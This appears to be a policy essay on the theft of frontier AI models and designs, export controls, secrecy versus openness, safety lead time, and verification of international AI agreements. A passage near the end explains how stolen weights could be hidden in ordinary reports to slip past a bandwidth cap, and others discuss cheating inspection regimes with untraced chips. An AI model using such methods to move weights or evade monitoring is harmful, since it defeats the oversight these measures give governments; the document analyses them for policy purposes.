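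Tests of another Chinese model suggest that a gap remained. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a British and American government assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the best closed models did so on about 20. It completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. These tests covered only hacking, so Sacks could still have been right about ordinary use.

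Distillation, or training a model on the answers of a rival's model, also leaves the copier dependent on the rival. The copier has to wait for the rival to release a model, much as the Soviets had to wait for IBM to release a computer before they could copy it.

### How much time copying saves

No one has measured how much time a stolen cluster design would save. RAND says that stolen algorithmic insights "could compress years of AI progress", but doesn't calculate how many. In historical cases, the time saved by copying varied widely.

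| Case | Time saved |
|---|---|
| IBM's operating systems | Roughly none, compared with the time IBM took to write them |
| Soviet copies of American microprocessors | Unknown; most appeared four to seven years after the originals |
| East German spying, 1970 to 1989 | About seven years of growth, if productivity rises 2 percent a year |
| China's EUV machine | Perhaps 13 to 15 years, if it makes working chips between 2028 and 2030 |

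The East German figure uses the published estimate of a 15 percent gain. With the working paper's estimate, the figure would be between one and two years. The EUV figure compares the Chinese schedule with that of ASML, which took about 18 years to go from a prototype in 2001 to chips on the market in 2019. This comparison depends on a forecast, and much of the saving would come from hiring experienced people and knowing that the method works rather than from stolen files.

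Suppose a state has a fifth of its rival's computing power and is a year behind in algorithms. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, the state needs 2.8 times as much as its rival for the same result, so it can do about a fourteenth as much useful training. Stealing all of the rival's algorithmic insights would raise that to a fifth. The remaining gap, caused by the shortage of chips, would equal about 19 months of algorithmic progress at the same rate.

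The time saved by copying a cluster design also shrinks while the state builds. If construction takes 18 months and the largest site keeps doubling in size every seven months, the largest site will be about six times as big by the time the copy is running. A stolen design might plausibly save several months to a year or two for a state with plenty of chips and experienced engineers, but it may save almost nothing for a state without the chips. Stolen manufacturing know-how could save much more time, but the evidence for that is mostly a prototype that had yet to make a chip.

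## The policy dispute over secrecy, speed and agreement

Even people who agree on how much copying helps a rival disagree about what to do. Some want to seal the clusters and limit what each person knows. Others would rather outbuild the rival and keep it buying American chips. Still others want to publish the research so that outsiders can check it, or negotiate limits under which a theft would matter less. These camps overlap. Nvidia wants to sell chips widely and has also signed a statement in favour of open models, and Lisa Thiergart, first author of the SL5 draft, previously co-wrote a study on verifying international agreements.

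### Sealing the sites

Gladstone AI, the SL5 Task Force and IAPS want hardened sites, tighter control of knowledge, and government help with both. Harris and Harris of Gladstone write that until the AI companies are secure, "there is no lead for us to lose". American agencies can't lawfully spy on American companies but Chinese agencies can try, so the Chinese government may learn of an advance at OpenAI before the American government does. Harris and Harris think any national AI project would need a new, secure data centre and operations to disrupt rivals' projects. IAPS asks for less: a security standard, public research money, a way to share news of incidents, and a shift away from Chinese-made components.

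This position depends on four assumptions. The first, that states can steal from today's sites, is well supported. The second is that what they steal would help them a lot, which depends on the chips they have. The third is that a sealed site would keep them out, which is untested because nobody has yet built an SL5 training site. The fourth is that companies are unwilling to pay for enough security themselves. If the measures include vetting staff, the objection about discrimination also applies.

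Gladstone claims, citing its sources, that states regularly steal leading models. This is hard to reconcile with the gap between American and Chinese models, which IFP, a Washington think tank, puts at about eight months. Even if thefts are that common, they haven't closed the gap, perhaps because China is keeping stolen models for secret use or lacks the chips to serve them to the public.

### Building faster and selling widely

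As the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks argued that the United States wins if most of the world runs on American chips and models. Nvidia has a commercial reason to agree. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the chip controls a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. On this view, a Chinese developer that can't buy from Nvidia will help Huawei improve its chips and software.

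Sacks later said that a Chinese open model had caught up with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. His remark fits this position, because secrecy protects little if the rival has already caught up. According to The Cipher Brief, some people in Washington reacted by warning that export controls were slowing American companies down.

The argument holds only if dependence is worth more than the computing power China gets in the meantime. IFP disagrees that it is. It estimates that controls on chipmaking equipment give the United States an advantage of 50 to 100 times in producing AI computing power, but only about 10 times in access to it, because China also buys, smuggles and rents American chips and has others made abroad. Closing these channels could raise the advantage in access to well over 100 times and add several months to the American lead. Chips are also in short supply, so American companies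 can't use the ones sold to China.

Keeping China dependent on American chips also requires China to keep buying them. In September 2025 China's internet regulator reportedly told large companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. If the Chinese government reads American officials' arguments for keeping China dependent, it will presumably try to avoid that dependence.

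*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) calls for democracies to build more quickly together, though not for a faster build-out overall. It argues that the build-out should stay centred in democratic countries, and that a closer race puts more pressure on those countries to cut corners on safety.

### Publishing the research

A researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote the essay *Total research transparency would be nice* just after METR had spent months assessing whether four leading companies might lose control of their models. METR's staff had to explain in advance why each fact they wanted to publish was relevant to that risk. They couldn't ask open-ended questions, such as how a company trained its model, and the companies could redact the answers. A friend of the researcher compared this to checking a building's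 security without the blueprints, by asking the owner which doors might be unlocked.

If all research were open, outsiders could look for problems nobody had thought to ask about and check whether a company was following a rule. The METR researcher admits that the United States would have to give up a large part of its lead. The case for openness therefore depends on better oversight being worth more than the help a careless rival would get.

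There is also an economic argument for openness. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies competing to advance from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months when they race, but would take 69 under a common rule that maximised their joint interests. If every company published its findings immediately, they would slow to the same pace without a rule, because none could get ahead. The numbers are illustrative, and Gan notes that published findings also reach foreign rivals. Openness could therefore slow the race between American companies while helping Chinese ones.

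Developers can publish their research without releasing model weights. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would publish nearly all research but keep the weights secure. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others defended open weights in a joint statement in July 2026, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the leading developers of closed models were not among the signatories when the statement was first published.

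One commenter worried about AI safety wanted almost the opposite of this idea. Responding to *AI 2040 Plan A*, the group's announcement of its proposals, the commenter wanted to limit research knowledge to vetted people and treat spreading it as a serious crime. This would slow AI research drastically, which the commenter considered most of the benefit.

### Agreeing on limits

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would cap the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a system based on nuclear treaties, in which an international agency would certify each country's AI regulation and only certified countries could import advanced chips. The AI Futures Project's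 Plan A is a US-Chinese deal that starts in 2029, pauses AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resumes it in 2040. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues for a more modest approach that he calls "AI safety in parallel".

Such limits would make a stolen training method harder to turn into a lead, because neither side could train beyond a certain size and inspectors would watch the chips. Stolen weights, however, would immediately put a secret project level with the most advanced models allowed under the limits. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that weight theft would complicate coordination between countries, so even supporters of a treaty need well-guarded sites.

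*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that if chip controls and very strong security kept the United States ahead, it could regulate frontier AI at home and might not need an international agreement, at least for a while.

### Does theft leave less time for safety?

Much of the case for security depends on an argument about lead time:

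1. The leading developer is some months ahead of its nearest rival.
2. It can spend some of those months on safety work and still be ahead.
3. Theft moves the rival forward and shortens the lead.
4. A developer with a shorter lead spends less time on safety.
5. Less time on safety makes a disaster more likely.
6. Preventing theft therefore makes a disaster less likely.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives a way to put numbers on the lead. He describes the follower's progress like this:

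follower's speed = its own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second term is diffusion, the knowledge that reaches the follower from the leader. In his example, the follower starts six months behind and the diffusion rate, δ, is about 0.106, so diffusion closes roughly a tenth of the gap each month. At first, diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six, because it has less left to learn from the leader as the gap narrows.

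Setting δ to zero in the same equation raises the catch-up time to about 20 months, so perfect secrecy would give a paused leader eight more months for safety work. Security in practice would gain it less time, since knowledge also spreads through published papers, hiring and the study of products on sale. This diffusion is gradual, but a thief who stole the weights and had enough chips to use them could wipe out the lead in a day.

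How much a thief gains also depends on the cost of running the model. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), if new abilities come mostly from using more computing power per answer, a thief avoids the cost of training but still pays the higher running costs. IFP worries more about a model that can do AI research by itself, because a thief could use it to develop its successors. In both cases, a state with a tenth of the owner's computing power would get much less from the weights than the owner does.

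The argument's weakest assumption is that a leader would use its extra time for safety. No single company can use America's lead over China this way, because another American company may be only weeks behind it. In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, so Gan expects it not to slow them down. Security against China would create time for safety, but companies would probably need a common rule before they used that time.

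Even a leader that slows down can do so at the wrong time. In Gan's example, two kinds of domestic safety rule lower the leader's risk of catastrophe but raise the world's risk. Both delay the leader late in the process, when the follower can catch up and have a very capable model too.

Theft could also reduce safety without changing what the leader does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that thieves would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage companies to release models safely. A stolen model would come with its developer's safety training, but whoever holds the weights can undo it with further training.

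The main reply to the lead-time argument is that secrecy and talk of a race provoke the copying they are meant to prevent. A government that can't see what its rival is building may assume the worst and send spies to find out. It has more reason to do so if it reads recommendations that the rival pair its secure data centre with operations to disrupt foreign projects. *AI Security Priorities* warns that theft makes a race worse, so each side may be right about one half of a cycle in which secrecy and talk of a race lead to theft, and theft intensifies the race.

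The timing supports only a weaker version of this reply. China has put more than $150 billion into its chip industry since 2014, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, and much of that came before the United States restricted AI chip exports to China in October 2022. Linwei Ding began copying Google's files in May 2022, and the judge found that he wanted to enrich himself. American hostility may well have made Chinese efforts larger and more urgent, but Chinese companies would have had good reasons to copy Google without it.

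### Why a company may spend too little on security

IAPS argues that private firms are likely to underinvest in security because they don't bear all the harm from a breach, which includes harm to national security and to competitors.

Suppose a theft would cost a company $1 billion in lost business and everyone else $9 billion, and a $200 million security programme would make the theft ten percentage points less likely. The company declines the programme because it would expect to save only $100 million, even though the expected saving for everyone, including the company, is $1 billion.

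Delay adds to the cost of security. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that opening three months late costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $178 million of its roughly $10 billion lifetime value. If the loss grows in proportion to size, shielding that delays a thousand-megawatt site by three months would cost nearly $1.8 billion, on top of the price of the shielding itself. A former OpenAI researcher, who called this a guess, told Harris and Harris that executives understood the danger from spies but expected little punishment for bad security, whereas they would lose power and glory if they fell behind.

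The argument has limits, because companies have billions of dollars of their own at stake and already spend heavily on security. Correcting the incentive would help, but an organisation with every reason to protect a secret can still do it badly. Governments suffer much more of the harm from their own breaches, yet foreign spies frequently break into their systems too, as IAPS admits. In 2015, for example, the US personnel office lost the security clearance files of more than 20 million people.

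| Remedy | How it changes the company's decision | Main weakness against theft by states |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy | Public money covers part of the cost | Taxpayers may fund work that rich companies would have done anyway |
| Mandate | Every covered company accepts the same cost and delay | It needs a tested standard and doesn't bind foreign rivals |
| Liability | The company pays for harm to others | Victims may never learn of the theft or be able to prove their losses |
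| Incident reporting | Officials learn who was attacked and how | Companies can report only what they notice |

Subsidies make the most sense for research that every company could use and none wants to fund alone, such as protecting AI chips against side channels. IAPS suggests adding two programme managers at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, for hardware and supply chains. A demonstration site would also be affordable. IFP cites RAND estimates of $37 million to $50 million for a small secure inference centre and $277 million to $345 million for a full-scale one. Even the full-scale centre would cost less than one percent as much as the New Carlisle cluster, though it would only run models, not train them.

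A mandate is the only one of the four that directly addresses the race between American companies, because a firm loses less by slowing down if its competitors must slow down too. But the government would have to know what to require, and the SL5 draft still has large gaps. Requiring something close to SL3 now and adding stricter rules later would be easier to defend than ordering everyone to build shielded halls.

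Liability works better for ordinary accidents than for theft by foreign states. If a foreign agency copies a model, nobody may find out for years, and no court can easily set damages for harm to national security. The damages could also exceed what the company is worth. A company that fears lawsuits might also search less carefully for intruders, or not report them.

Incident reporting would cost little and could start soon. IAPS proposes including near misses and covering AI data centres under the federal incident-reporting law for critical infrastructure. The reports would give the government better evidence for the other three remedies. Careful companies find more break-ins, so officials should avoid treating a long list of reports as proof of bad security. Companies would probably report more honestly if they had some protection from lawsuits.

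### Inspectors inside sealed sites

Security rules are meant to keep the number of outsiders in a cluster as low as possible, but a treaty might require regular visits by a rival's inspectors. The Soviet Union rejected on-site inspection of its weapons for decades as a cover for spying, then accepted it in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. An AI cluster is harder to inspect without exposing secrets, because an inspector can count missiles without learning how to build one but might learn a valuable technique from a glance at a screen in a data centre.

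Some checks need little access to secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure no one removes any. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds satellite images, suppliers' records and checks of a building's design for hidden rooms, as in nuclear inspections.

Establishing what the chips are doing is harder. One of Scher and Thiergart's more promising ideas is to divide them into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. The chips could still answer text questions but couldn't work together efficiently on a large training run, and inspectors wouldn't have to read any code. The SL5 draft has a similar cap on outgoing data, but applies it to a whole enclave. Strong weight security also helps inspectors, because if a model can't leave a site, they can monitor every use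 of it by watching that site.

Checking the details of a training run exposes more information. The two countries could repeat parts of the run in a data centre that both trust not to leak, but Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order". They think that most of the technical methods need years of development and that physical inspections could often replace them. IFP recommends building a pilot data centre designed for verification and having American intelligence agencies try to cheat the checks.

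The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to Plan A, compares several ways to balance secrecy and inspection. All keep model weights secured and let each government see how the other is using its chips.

| Arrangement | Who sees the research | Guess at the share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost everyone, immediately | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors inside a boundary, who may go home; edited reports for others | 47% |
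| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave or send information out | 14% |

The AI Futures Project calls these estimates very rough and says its members are not security experts. If the estimates are even roughly right, keeping research inside a guarded site achieves fairly little unless the people doing it stay there too. The group prefers total transparency because it fears bad regulation more than secret projects.

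Its safeguard for the weights looks too weak. It would limit a research site's outgoing data to about one megabyte a second and require the operators to publish a copy of everything that left. At that rate, two terabytes of weights would take 23 days to send, or about a day and a half if a thief could compress them by a factor of 16. Buyers would bid for the bandwidth and the public could examine the traffic, so an obvious theft would attract attention. But someone who hid the weights in ordinary reports could then collect them from a public website.

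Secret sites are the other problem. The AI Futures Project thinks governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A*. If a country owned the equivalent of five million H100s, the untraced 1.5 percent would equal 75,000. Running at 40 percent of their top speed, those chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 39 days. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says a project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. That is less reassuring during a pause, because the open projects have stopped.

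Gan calculates how long such a pause could last. Both sides' computing power keeps growing, so the time a cheating follower needs to reach the frozen frontier falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years. In his example, the leader needs about 6.9 months' warning for both sides to benefit from the deal, so the deal could last 18.9 months. If monitoring cost twice as much, neither side would have reason to start. If it cost half as much, the deal could last 31.8 months, which is still short of the 60 months intended for Plan A's pause.

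Gan counts only the money spent on monitoring, not the secrets that inspectors might learn. Counting those secrets too would shorten these periods, especially at sites with much valuable research. The equipment itself should be affordable. Kokotajlo estimates that it would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new data centre, or between $39 million and $393 million for one as expensive as New Carlisle.

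### States with no frontier developer

Most governments have no leading AI company to protect. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, and everyone else depends on what they choose to sell. When Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide in June 2026 because of an American order, companies in allied countries lost access without warning. The French president said European governments couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

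Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny GPS service in a crisis, and Europe built its own system despite decades of alliance. Frontier AI is harder to duplicate because the cost of a leading training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Britain is expanding its public computing power twentyfold by 2030, but Isambard-AI, the supercomputer at the centre of that effort, draws about five megawatts, roughly 0.5% of what New Carlisle uses.

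They recommend cheaper kinds of independence. A country could spend tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars to run open or licensed models on its own computers for government and essential services. Adapting an open model to a national language might cost a few million. The country should store the weights itself, because a foreign government could block a download site as easily as it could block a paid service. It would also need enough hardware to run the models, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3.

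These countries can do all this without stealing anything, but only while someone keeps publishing good models. They therefore have a strong interest in open weights and little reason to welcome American plans to keep customers dependent. Hosting foreign clusters gives them some influence, since they can tax and inspect the buildings, but it can also bring new conditions. The United Arab Emirates, for example, had to accept limits on its cooperation with China. Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller states to negotiate guarantees of continued access, as they would for energy.

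China's government makes a similar argument on a much larger scale. In April 2018 the United States banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. ZTE had to stop most of its business until Washington lifted the ban that July. In May, Xi Jinping told Chinese scientists that the country could not get core technologies by asking, buying or begging, a phrase that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, echoed in 2026. In April 2025 Xi called for self-reliance in AI, including advanced chips and basic software. Researchers at Tsinghua University make the same case with the phrase "No chip, no AI," quoted by Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

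This is a reasonable argument for developing Chinese chips, but it doesn't require or excuse theft. It also means that China would probably keep building its own chip industry even if Nvidia were allowed to sell it everything, because a later US president could bring the controls back.
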